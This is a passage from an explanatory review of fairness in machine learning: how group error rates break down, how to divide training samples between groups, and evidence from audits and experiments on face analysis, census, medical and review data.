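where N, B and V are each group's noise, bias and variance.

Suppose that 80% of patients with certain symptoms survive, in both groups. The best rule predicts survival and is wrong 20% of the time. Group A has plenty of data, so 95% of possible training sets lead to that rule, and the other 5% lead to the opposite one. A's expected error is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%. Group B has little data, and only 70% of training sets lead to the right rule, so its expected error is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%. With enough data from both groups, both errors would fall to 20% and the 15-point gap would vanish. (For yes/no predictions, the formula gives noise and variance weights that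 depend on how often training finds the best rule. For squared error the three parts simply add up.)

More examples reduce variance but not noise, because a hundred thousand patients with the same sparse records are as hard to tell apart as a hundred. Reducing noise takes new features, such as laboratory results. A more flexible model reduces bias, and a larger dataset makes such a model easier to fit. When one rule is used for everybody, adding examples from B alone can also change the bias, because it gives B more influence on that rule.

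Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected errors for both without new features or some added bias or variance. A fairness constraint may therefore close the gap in error by making predictions worse for the group that had the lower error. They argue that developers should find out whether bias, variance or noise contributes most to the gap before they impose a constraint.

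It is hard to measure exactly how much of a model's error comes from bias, variance and noise. Developers can estimate variance by retraining on many random subsets of their data, but noise and bias are both defined relative to the best possible rule, which nobody knows. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) makes the same point about experiments in general. Comparing two models is easier because noise is the same for both and cancels out.

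### Learning curves for each group

Chen and colleagues get round part of the difficulty with a learning curve for each group, which shows how the group's error falls as its number of training examples grows. They fit the formula

error_g = α_g × n_g^(−β_g) + δ_g

where n_g is the number of examples from group g, α_g and β_g set the height and steepness of the curve, and δ_g is the error that would remain with unlimited data. δ_g contains the noise and any lasting bias. If two groups have the same δ, more data will eventually close the gap between them, and if the δs differ, part of the gap will stay.

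The gap need not shrink steadily as the sample grows. Chen and colleagues give the example of two error curves, 100/n² + 1 and 50/n, which cross at about n = 2 and n = 48. A developer who stopped collecting data near n = 48 would see almost no gap, but with more data it would reopen and approach 1. Estimating δ from a fitted curve is also unreliable, because at realistic sample sizes the falling part of the curve hides it.

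The first of their three experiments used 32,561 American census records from the Adult dataset, a third of them from women. A random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, without using the person's sex as an input. The overall error rate was lower for women, but the model missed 44.8% of high-earning women, compared with 38.8% of high-earning men. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men.

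As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners shrank by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that with unlimited data this gap would be about 4 points, while the gap in false positives would stay at about 8. More census records would therefore narrow only the first gap. Noise probably accounts for much of what remains. One method estimated it at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women.

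Chen and colleagues then looked for places where better features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. They suggest that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could reduce the difference.

The intensive-care experiment predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients in Boston. Group size was a poor guide to error. The 832 Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, below that of the 18,377 white patients. Death rates did not explain the differences, since Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different errors. More training data lowered the error for every group and narrowed some of the gaps. Among patients whose notes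 concerned cancer, however, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "other", and more training data did not reliably reduce it. For these patients, Chen and colleagues recommend collecting more about each person, such as laboratory results and a fuller history.

In the third experiment, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them for books by women. Its mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Adding reviews in the existing proportions lowered both errors but left a gap. Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same level. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, so a shortage of reviews could explain the whole gap.

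This is the paper's clearest case for collecting more data from one group, but the limits of the fitted curves seem implausible. They put the error with unlimited data at about 0.001 for both groups, which would mean predicting star ratings from text almost perfectly. The matching limits are therefore weak evidence that the two groups have equal noise. The experiment that changed the mix of the two groups is more convincing.

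### Why small groups can lose positive predictions

The model in the income experiment missed more women than men, even though its overall error was lower for women. In *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2023) argue that small samples push predictions in a particular direction. If all 4 similar people in a sample are positive, it would be rash to conclude that everyone like them is. They propose the rule of succession, an old formula that estimates the probability of a positive as (K + 1)/(N + 2) when K of N people are positive. The formula assumes that every probability was equally likely before anyone saw the sample.

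Suppose a dataset has 80 people from the majority and 20 from a minority, 20% of each group is positive, and one feature marks the positives perfectly. With add-one smoothing, the estimated probability that someone with that feature is positive is 17/18 (0.94) for the majority and 5/6 (0.83) for the minority. The minority's estimate is lower only because it is based on 4 people instead of 16.

Both numbers are above one half, so a classifier with the usual threshold would still classify both people as positive. The difference matters when the score itself has consequences or when the threshold is high.

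O'Neill and Costello also describe an effect of the threshold on groups with a low base rate, meaning a small share of positives. A decision tree sorts people into small clusters called leaves and predicts "positive" where more than half of a leaf is positive. Suppose every leaf holds five people and the positives fall into leaves at random. If 30% of a group is positive, about 16% of its leaves have a positive majority, and if 10% is positive, fewer than 1% do. Collecting data on more people would not remove this effect, because it comes from the low base rate.

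Real features sort people much better than chance, so real losses are smaller. O'Neill and Costello cite a random forest on the Adult data that predicted high incomes for 8% of women, when 11% had them, and for 26% of men, when 30% had them. They tested their account on more than 70 ways of dividing the Adult and COMPAS data into a majority and a minority. In Adult, the correlation between a group's base rate and the model's under-prediction was 0.50, and adding a measure of leaf size raised it only to 0.56. In COMPAS, the correlation was 0.86, and adding leaf size did not raise it. Base rates therefore accounted for most of the predictive power, and the evidence that small leaves cause the shortfall is thin.

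### A scaling law for group error

Chen's learning curves relate a group's error to its own examples. But a group in a shared model also learns from everyone else's data, since some patterns are common to all. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for this:

error_g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

- σ_g² × n_g^(−p) is the error that only the group's own n_g examples can reduce. σ_g² sets its size and p sets how fast it falls. With p = 1, ten times as many examples cut it by 90%, and with p = 0.5 by 68%.
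- τ_g² × n^(−q) falls with the total number of examples n, whichever group they come from.
- δ_g is the error that no amount of data removes.

If developers fit a separate classifier for each group, data from the other groups doesn't help, and τ is zero. σ is zero if group membership makes no difference to the right prediction. A case between these two is a linear model in which income has the same effect on repayment in both groups, but each group has its own starting level. Records from both groups help to estimate the effect of income, but only B's records help to estimate B's starting level.

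### Dividing a fixed sample between groups

Suppose developers can afford n examples and want the lowest error over the whole population. Group g makes up a share γ_g of the population and gets a share α_g of the sample, which Rolf and colleagues call its allocation. With n fixed, the τ and δ terms do not depend on the allocation, so the developers need to minimise only

Σ γ_g × σ_g² × (α_g × n)^(−p)

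At the best allocation, moving one example from one group to another cannot help. The benefit of one more example must therefore be equal in every group. That benefit is proportional to γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−(p+1)), and setting it equal across groups gives

α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ σ²)^(1/(p+1))

where the sum runs over all the groups.

When p = 1, the exponent is one half. If the minority is 10% of the population and σ is the same in both groups, the minority's share of the sample should be √0.1/(√0.1 + √0.9) = 0.316/1.265 ≈ 25%. The table compares this allocation with two more familiar ones. It includes only the error that depends on the allocation, in units of σ²/n.

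| Minority's share of the sample | Minority's error | Majority's error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the population | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25%, the best allocation | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50%, equal numbers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the minority's share of the sample from 10% to 25% cuts its error by 60% and the overall error by a fifth, while increasing the majority's error only slightly. So even a developer who cares only about average error should over-sample a small group. Rolf and colleagues prove that this holds for any group smaller than the average group size, as long as σ is equal across groups.

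The 25% figure depends on the inputs. With p = 0.5 the best share is 19%, and with p = 0.2 it is 14%. If the minority's σ² is four times the majority's and p is 1, the best share rises to 40%.

Equalising the groups' error rates is a different goal and needs a different sample. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) proves, in a model with a single feature, that the error rates match when n_A/n_B = σ_A²/σ_B², where n is the number of examples from each group and σ measures the noise in its labels. Equally noisy groups therefore need equal numbers of examples, whatever their shares of the population, as in the last row of the table.

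The formula also changes when everyone must share a single rule. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this case because American credit law, as lawyers commonly read it, rules out separate models by race or sex. For a linear model and groups whose features vary equally, their rule is

n_A/n_B = (λ σ_A) / ((1 − λ) σ_B)

where λ is the weight that the designer gives to A's error. With λ at 10% and equal noise, the minority's share of the sample is 10%, not 25%. The reason is that the shared rule is itself a weighted average of the best rules for the two groups. A mistake in estimating the minority's rule moves the shared rule by only a tenth as much, so precision there is worth less.

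The 10% answer is right for the designer's weighted error, but it may still serve the minority poorly. A designer who weighs both groups equally would sample them equally. Fallah and colleagues also find that when the groups' best rules differ a lot, and the designer must learn the distribution of features from the same sample, the best allocation moves towards equal numbers. Even then, chance errors in a shared rule can lower one group's error while raising the other's.

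### Five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested their law by training models at allocations from 0% to 100% with the total size fixed, using ten random draws of each. They added runs at other sizes and fitted the formula with separate exponents for each group. The last column of the table is calculated from those exponents and shows how much a tenfold increase in a group's data reduces the part of its error that depends on that data.

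| Prediction | Groups (population share) | Training examples | Drop with ten times the group's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the thing pictured move by air or land? | Animals (10%), vehicles | 10,000 | 66%, 71% |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Patients 55 and over (43%), younger | 4,092 | 37%, 26% |
| Star rating of a book review | History (38%), fantasy | 50,000 | 16%, 5% |
| Will a student earn an online certificate? | At most secondary schooling (16%), more | 3,897 | 28%, 14% |
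| Is income above $50,000? | Women (50%), men | 10,771 | 4%, 38% |

In the two image tasks, overall error rose steeply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures, and when older patients made up less than 20% of the skin images. In the other three tasks, overall error hardly changed with the mix of groups, although the best allocation always included some of each. Giving more weight to the smaller group helped most when the allocation was very uneven, but it helped less than choosing a better allocation.

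Changing the mix of groups in the training data often shifted each group's error a lot while overall error stayed flat, so developers can choose a mix that helps the worse-off group with almost no increase in average error. In some tasks the mix barely affects even the error for each group, and *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) investigates how to predict which tasks those are.

Most of the fitted exponents are far below 1, so the 25% in the worked example is nearer the top of the realistic range than the middle. The exponents are also sensitive to the choice of features. When Rolf and colleagues removed demographic features from the online course data, the exponent for students with less schooling rose from 0.14 to 1.0.

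More data does not always help, either. When one study's 7,401 skin images, all benign, were left out, a measure of how well the model ranked the remaining patients rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Planning a sample from a pilot

A developer who is about to collect data does not know σ, p or the other constants. Rolf and colleagues tried estimating them from a small pilot sample of the book reviews, with 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews. They trained models on many subsets of the pilot, fitted the scaling law, and calculated which mix of genres in a new sample of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews should give the lowest error for the worse-off genre. Then they drew that sample, trained on it and measured the result. They repeated everything with ten different pilots.

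On average, the suggested mix did better for the worse-off genre than mixes based on equal numbers or population shares, and its overall error was no higher. However, the suggested mixes varied widely.

| New sample | Size relative to the pilot | Suggested share of history reviews, ten pilots | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1× | 0.02% to 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2× | 0.01% to 5% | 6% |
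| 20,000 | 4× | 0.005% to 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 8× | 0.002% to 82% | 7% |

For the largest sample, one pilot implied collecting about one history review and another nearly 33,000, although the pilots came from the same source and differed only by chance. This happens because several curves can fit the pilot data about equally well but diverge when extrapolated to a sample eight times larger.

A team with one pilot sees only one of these suggestions and cannot tell whether it is the 0.002% or the 82%. The team can at least refit the law on random resamples of its pilot and see how much the suggestion changes. If it changes a lot, the team should not use the pilot to set the mix of a much larger dataset. Collecting in stages is safer, for example by doubling the data, refitting and then choosing the next batch.

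A minimum share for every group also protects against the steep losses at the extremes, but a 10% minimum would have excluded all of the best shares in the table. This pilot had 2,500 examples per group, which is more than many small groups will ever have.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, offer some evidence that a roughly right mix of groups may be enough. In their theoretical model with four groups, equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across groups, and a tenth of the mixes they tried reached at least 91.8%. They found a similar spread of good mixes in experiments on bird photographs, cars, faces and online comments. They also replace the pilot runs at many sizes with a calculation based on how easily a model can tell the groups and labels apart. From three unbalanced starting points, following this calculation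 raised accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal shares. But they chose those starting points because their theory predicted a large difference there, and they acknowledge that the estimates behind the calculation can be inaccurate on noisy data.

Medical statisticians can calculate how precise each patient's estimated risk will be before the data exists, using an assumed model and an expected mix of patients (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*). In one of the paper's examples, a model for the risk of acute kidney injury, an established rule for limiting overfitting requires at least 511 patients. With 795, the 95% uncertainty interval around a patient's risk would still average 13 percentage points wide for white patients, 24 for Black patients, 29 for Hispanic patients and 35 for Asian patients. The average chance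 of putting a patient on the wrong side of the treatment threshold would be 10% for white patients and 19% for Asian patients.

Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so halving the width of these intervals takes about four times as many patients. Narrowing the Asian patients' intervals to the width of the white patients' would take roughly seven times as many, if the mix stayed the same.

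This method has weaknesses that matter most for small groups. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* warns that the shortcut behind it relies on large-sample theory, and recommends checking important cases with full simulations. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) explains that the usual sample-size rules are designed for good average performance across possible datasets. A hospital collects only one dataset, so its model may perform worse than that average.

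## Does adding examples from a group close the gap?

The sampling plans in the previous section assume that more examples from a neglected group will lower that group's error. Commercial face analysis seems to support this assumption, since errors on dark-skinned women fell by half or more within months, after companies released new models that they linked to better training data. In controlled experiments, however, researchers have removed most or all of a group from the training data and often seen little change in its error. The effect of adding examples depends largely on whether the group needs a different rule from everyone else and whether its labels are right.

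### Commercial face analysis before and after an audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a photographed face as male or female. The programs were Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Common test sets had few dark-skinned women, so they built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and 21% of the set were dark-skinned women. The table gives the share of each group that the programs misclassified in 2017.

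| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Poor photographs probably did not cause the errors. The South African pictures had consistent lighting and poses, yet Microsoft's program misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women in them and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru could not trace the errors to the training data because none of the companies disclosed it.

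The companies received the results in December 2017, and all three released new versions within 190 days. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. The gap in error rate between the best- and worst-classified groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error fell too, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making the programs worse for lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

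IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of training data when they announced their updates. They did not publish the make-up of the new data or say what else had changed, so the follow-up audit is good evidence that the gap could be fixed but weaker evidence that data alone fixed it. The size of the improvement also depends on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own reconstruction of the test set, counting only answers in which its program had at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

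*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* describes a medical example. The Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, followed an almost entirely white group of Americans, and its formula for heart disease risk was inaccurate for other people. When researchers kept the same risk factors but recalculated their weights using data from racially diverse patients, the predictions became about equally good across racial groups.

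Official tests now cover a different task, face recognition, which searches for a person in a database of faces called a gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's tests of developers' algorithms. In the examples it highlights, East Asian women who are not in the gallery trigger false matches about 200 times as often as Eastern European women who are not in it, and West African women about 19 times as often. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

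The gallery explains some of this, since a person is more likely to be falsely matched when it contains many similar people. But it has only 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and fewer than half as many West African women, so most of both differences must come from the algorithms. The trend may be better in age estimation, where demographic disparities are falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade-press report from May 2026. False matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

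### Removing people and changing labels

Auditors of commercial products cannot alter the training data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues did so in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), using five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. In each, they compared a historically advantaged group with a disadvantaged one. The positive label was always the one that helps the person, such as good credit, no reoffending, or a diagnosis that leads to treatment.

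In one set of experiments, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In the other, they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged, so a group absent from training still counted in the results. They ran every experiment ten times, trained the models for accuracy alone, and left the sensitive attribute out of the inputs.

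The table shows the equal opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The figures are for logistic regression on tabular data and neural networks on image data.

| Data and groups | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
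| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime (by community), race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest radiographs, sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin photographs, skin tone | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

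Removing 80% of the group never changed the gap by more than 0.03. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in only two rows, Adult by sex and the chest radiographs. Flipping a fifth of the positive labels did more damage than removing 80% of the group in seven of the eight rows. In the Adult data, the model found 53% of high-earning women whether or not 80% of women were missing from training. It found 41% when all women were missing, and 40% when none were missing but a fifth of the high-earning women were mislabelled.

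The steadiness at 80% is less surprising given that an Adult training set that had lost 80% of its women still had about 1,700 or more. That is plenty for a simple model if most patterns are common to both sexes. The jump when the last women are removed may come from the few features whose link to income can't be learned from men's records. For example, Adult lists family relationship, with separate entries for husbands and wives, and a model trained only on men learns nothing about what "wife" implies for income.

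The Adult results by marital status show the opposite. The model found 37% of unmarried high earners when trained without any unmarried people, compared with 29% when the training data included them. About 45% of married people in the data have high incomes, against 7% of unmarried people, so a model trained only on married people probably gives everyone a higher score.

### Wrong labels and proxies

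Label bias (systematically wrong labels for one group) can come from uneven policing or from medical records that miss illness in people who have trouble getting care. Even a modest amount can change many decisions. Suppose a fifth of group B's positives are labelled negative. A model that can identify members of B will then estimate each member's probability of being positive at four fifths of its true value. Someone with a 60% chance of being positive gets a score of 48%, and a classifier that accepts only scores above 50% will reject them. Everyone in B with a true probability between 50% and 62.5% is rejected for the same reason.

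The model needs information that identifies members of B. Deleting the sensitive attribute rarely removes this information, because other features correlate with group membership and act as proxies for it. Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength by training a second classifier to predict the group from the remaining features. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Proxies were very strong in the chest radiographs (0.998), Adult by marital status (0.99), Crime (0.98) and Adult by sex (0.93). They were weak in COMPAS (0.69) and Folktables (0.68).

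The four datasets with the strongest proxies also had the four largest gaps after all the positive labels were flipped. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted, one at a time, the features that best predicted the group, label bias widened the gap less and less.

When a model's features are only weak proxies for group membership, the harm from flipping one group's labels spreads across both groups. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, and B makes up 40% of the people with some set of features, flipping a fifth of B's positive labels lowers the score of everyone with those features by 8%. On COMPAS, flipping all of the Black defendants' positive labels cut their true positive rate from 68% to 7%, but it also cut the white defendants' rate from 85% to 22%. The classifier became nearly useless, yet the gap barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.15. A support vector classifier, another standard model,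 did even worse on the same data. It found no positives in either group, so its gap was zero. A developer who looked only at the gap would consider that an improvement, so each group's rates have to be reported alongside it.

### Is a group better off left out?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude from these experiments that when labels are even slightly biased against a group, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. The next table gives the disadvantaged group's true positive rate under three conditions.

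| Disadvantaged group | Included, original labels | Included, 20% of positives flipped | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| Adult, unmarried people | 29% | 22% | 37% |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 68% | 55% | 72% |
| Crime, non-white communities | 57% | 50% | 63% |
| Folktables, non-white people | 79% | 77% | 78% |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 82% | 78% | 85% |
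| Chest radiographs, women | 44% | 40% | 39% |
| Skin photographs, dark skin | 61% | 53% | 58% |

Leaving the group out did better than including it with biased labels in seven of eight rows, though in two of those by only one point. The comparison is noisy. When Ceccon and colleagues left the group out under the same label bias, the gap changed by −0.11 ± 0.17 on Crime, −0.09 ± 0.17 on German credit and −0.01 ± 0.08 on Adult by sex (mean ± standard deviation; negative numbers mean the gap narrowed). The change was clearly larger than its standard deviation only for marital status (−0.13 ± 0.06), where leaving the group out had narrowed the gap even with the original labels.

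The pattern may be real, since it is an average over ten runs, but a developer who trains once on one dataset could easily get the opposite result. A model can also reach a higher true positive rate by predicting positive more often for everyone, which produces more false positives. The safer conclusion is that a 20% rate of wrong labels can cancel the benefit of including a group. In the Adult dataset, grouped by sex, leaving women out widened the gap by 0.13 when their labels were right and made almost no difference when a fifth of the positives were wrong.

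Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled examples from a disadvantaged group for testing first and training second, and comparing several possible target labels before choosing one. Testing on labels with the same bias as the training labels would hide the problem, because the model would be scored as correct whenever it repeated the error.

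### When the mix of groups matters

Ceccon and colleagues shrank the training set when they removed people. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* keeps the total fixed and changes only the mix of groups, which isolates the effect of allocation. The experiments start with a model trained on a random part of the data and retrain its last layer on 11 sets, in which one group's share rises from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The tasks include detecting fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs, classifying skin lesions and spotting toxic comments online. The groups are defined by attributes such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray.

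For each pair of groups, the researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy against a group's share of the retraining data, then averaged the slopes. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that a group's accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0 to 100%. The chest radiograph model did equally well on older patients whether it was retrained only on them or without any of them. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its retraining data included none from that source.

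The usual explanations for why some groups respond to added examples and others don't are the group's share of the original training data, the first model's accuracy on the group, and the balance of its positive and negative labels, but none of these correlated consistently with the slope. Patients with medical support devices, for example, made up less than a fifth of the original data but gained nothing when their share was later increased.

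The paper instead proposes the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the last layer uses that list to make the decision. If sick men and sick women get similar lists, and healthy men and healthy women do too, then examples from either sex train the last layer in the same way. If the lists differ by sex, the last layer needs examples from both.

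In one demonstration, a model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the researchers coloured the digits red or green at random. Colour is unrelated to the answer, and the mix of colours made almost no difference to accuracy. The answer does depend on which digit is shown, and accuracy on digits below five dropped sharply when the retraining data had few of them.

The mathematical version measures separation by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups give to any set of representations. It is 0 when the groups overlap completely and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Suppose that, among people with the same label, the distance between the groups is at most ε. If developers retrain the last layer on two different mixes, then for either group

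change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and the overall change is one point, no group's accuracy can change by more than five points, because each group's results must be within ε of the shared results for each label both before and after the mix changes.

The bound holds when accuracy is averaged over the two labels, as in the paper's experiments, or when the groups have the same base rate. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical representations for each label, but 90% of A and 10% of B are positive. A classifier that always predicts positive and one that always predicts negative both have 50% overall accuracy, but accuracy on A is 90% with the first and 10% with the second. When groups have different base rates, changing their mix changes the share of positives in the training data, which can push a classifier toward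 predicting one label.

The bound is also loose. In the digit experiment, the distance was 0.17 between low and high digits and about half that between red and green ones, so the formula would allow changes of 34 and 17 points. The estimated distance between the colours was about the same as between two random halves of the data, because estimates of this distance run too high in small samples. This is a problem for studying small groups, and the smallest group in the skin data had 60 images.

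The better evidence for the hypothesis is empirical. Across the real datasets, groups with more separate representations consistently had steeper slopes. When the researchers trained a model to keep the groups closer together, the distance between them fell by about 13% and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. The change in slope is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it is very small.

The theorem assumes that only the last layer changes, so the representation stays fixed. The researchers also retrained whole networks and trained some from scratch. Separation still predicted which groups would be sensitive to the mix (correlations from 0.33 to 0.93), but the effect of the mix on a group's loss was up to ten times as steep. So even if a group's loss barely changes with the mix when only the last layer is retrained, the group's examples may still have mattered when the network first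 learned its representations.

Teams that adapt existing models should measure separation before collecting data. With two large radiology models, balancing by sex or race made little difference, while balancing by type of imaging procedure or angle of view raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 points.

### Samples that are fair but unrepresentative

*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* reaches a related conclusion by varying the make-up of samples from real datasets. In its one-feature theory, groups with noisier labels need more examples to reach the same error, so making a sample representative can conflict with making errors equal. For example, if a group makes up a tenth of the population and its labels have four times the noise variance of everyone else's, it must supply 80% of the sample for errors to be equal. If instead the majority's noise variance were more than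 nine times the minority's, equal error would require the minority's share of the sample to be smaller than its share of the population. In the experiments, sampling procedures that aimed for equal performance often over-sampled the majority.

One experiment trained models to predict recovery in intensive care, using samples of 2,000 patients with 200 different mixes of patient groups. Increasing a group's share of the sample generally improved its results, or at least did not harm them, but the gains were sometimes small. At least one mix of ages made the model rank older and younger patients equally well, but no mix made it rank patients equally well across ethnic groups or between the sexes.

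Collecting the patients hospital by hospital gave a different result. For ethnicity and sex, raising one group's share above its level in the test data made the model worse for both groups. A likely reason is that few hospitals have many patients from the group, so a sample that favours it draws on a narrower range of hospitals. Adding examples from a group can therefore make the data less varied in other ways.

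On the Adult dataset, changing the shares of race, age and sex groups had little effect except at 0% and 100%, much as Ceccon and colleagues found. Using more and deeper decision trees reduced the gap between men and women in true positive rates whatever the mix of groups. It usually raised overall accuracy too, though accuracy began to fall with the largest models. In Chen and colleagues' terms, part of the gap was bias, meaning error from too simple a model.

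### How far the benchmark results reach

Several of the results showing no change come from test sets too small to detect one. German credit has 1,000 applicants, so a 10% test set has about 19 people aged 25 or under, of whom about 11 are good risks. One extra mistake among those 11 moves the group's true positive rate by nine points. On Crime, the rate for the disadvantaged communities is calculated from about 15 cases. A measured gap that stays at 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.13, is compatible with a real change of several points.

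The test data were also "unbiased" only in the sense that Ceccon and colleagues had added no bias to them. COMPAS labels record whether the justice system caught someone reoffending, and uneven policing affects those records. The results therefore measure how well models reproduce each dataset's labels, and a group could be worse off in ways the test cannot detect.

Simple models probably understate the effect of missing groups. A logistic regression applies one set of weights to everybody, and removing 80% of a group barely changes those weights. On Adult, removing all the women cut the true positive rate for women from 53% to 41% with logistic regression and from 54% to 34% with a random forest. Removing 80% of them, however, lowered the rate by only two points even with the random forest. The result also depends on the measure. In the skin photographs, the equal opportunity gap did not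 change significantly, but the difference in balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) went from slightly favouring dark skin to favouring light skin by 3 or 4 points.

None of this contradicts the face analysis results. Classifying the faces of darker-skinned women may require visual patterns that a network trained mostly on lighter faces never learned, whereas age and education probably predict employment in much the same way across the racial groups in Folktables. Adding data should help most when a group requires patterns the model has not learned, provided that the labels are right. Large networks learn their own features in such cases, and the tabular experiments provide little evidence about them.

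### What the EU AI Act asks of training data

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which biases those are, or how much work is enough to find and correct them. Counting the people in each group is the easiest check, but a dataset with equal numbers can still have wrong labels and strong proxies for group membership.

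They propose a "data bias profile" with a measure for each fault:

- the difference between the groups' shares of the data, for underrepresentation;
- how much better a model separates positives from negatives in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one, for label bias;
- how well the other features predict group membership, for proxies.

None of the three measures requires a clean outside dataset. When Ceccon and colleagues injected one fault at a time, the matching measure rose and the other two stayed roughly level on nearly every dataset, except COMPAS, where the label bias measure barely moved. They set no thresholds for an acceptable score and acknowledge that such measures may not distinguish wrong labels from a real difference between groups. A provider who finds a high score still has to investigate how the labels were recorded.

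## When the people served differ from the people in the data

When the target population differs from the people in the training data, whether a fairness result still holds depends on what differs and on which fairness measure the developers used. If an illness becomes rarer in one group, for example, true positive rates can stay equal across groups while selection rates that were equal become unequal.

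### What can change, and which measures survive

*Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 100,000 faces in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and lists the ways training and target data can differ. Three of these matter most for fairness between groups.

- Changed features: the people in a group have different features from those in the data, but people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome. A lender's new branch may attract applicants with lower incomes, although applicants with any given income repay as often as before. Researchers call this covariate shift.
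- Changed base rates within groups: a group has more or fewer positives, but its positives look like the earlier positives and its negatives like the earlier negatives. A disease may spread in one group while its symptoms stay the same.
- Changed group shares: one group makes up more of the population, but nothing changes inside either group.

People with the same features can also start to have different outcomes, as when a recession makes borrowers with good records default. This is called concept shift.

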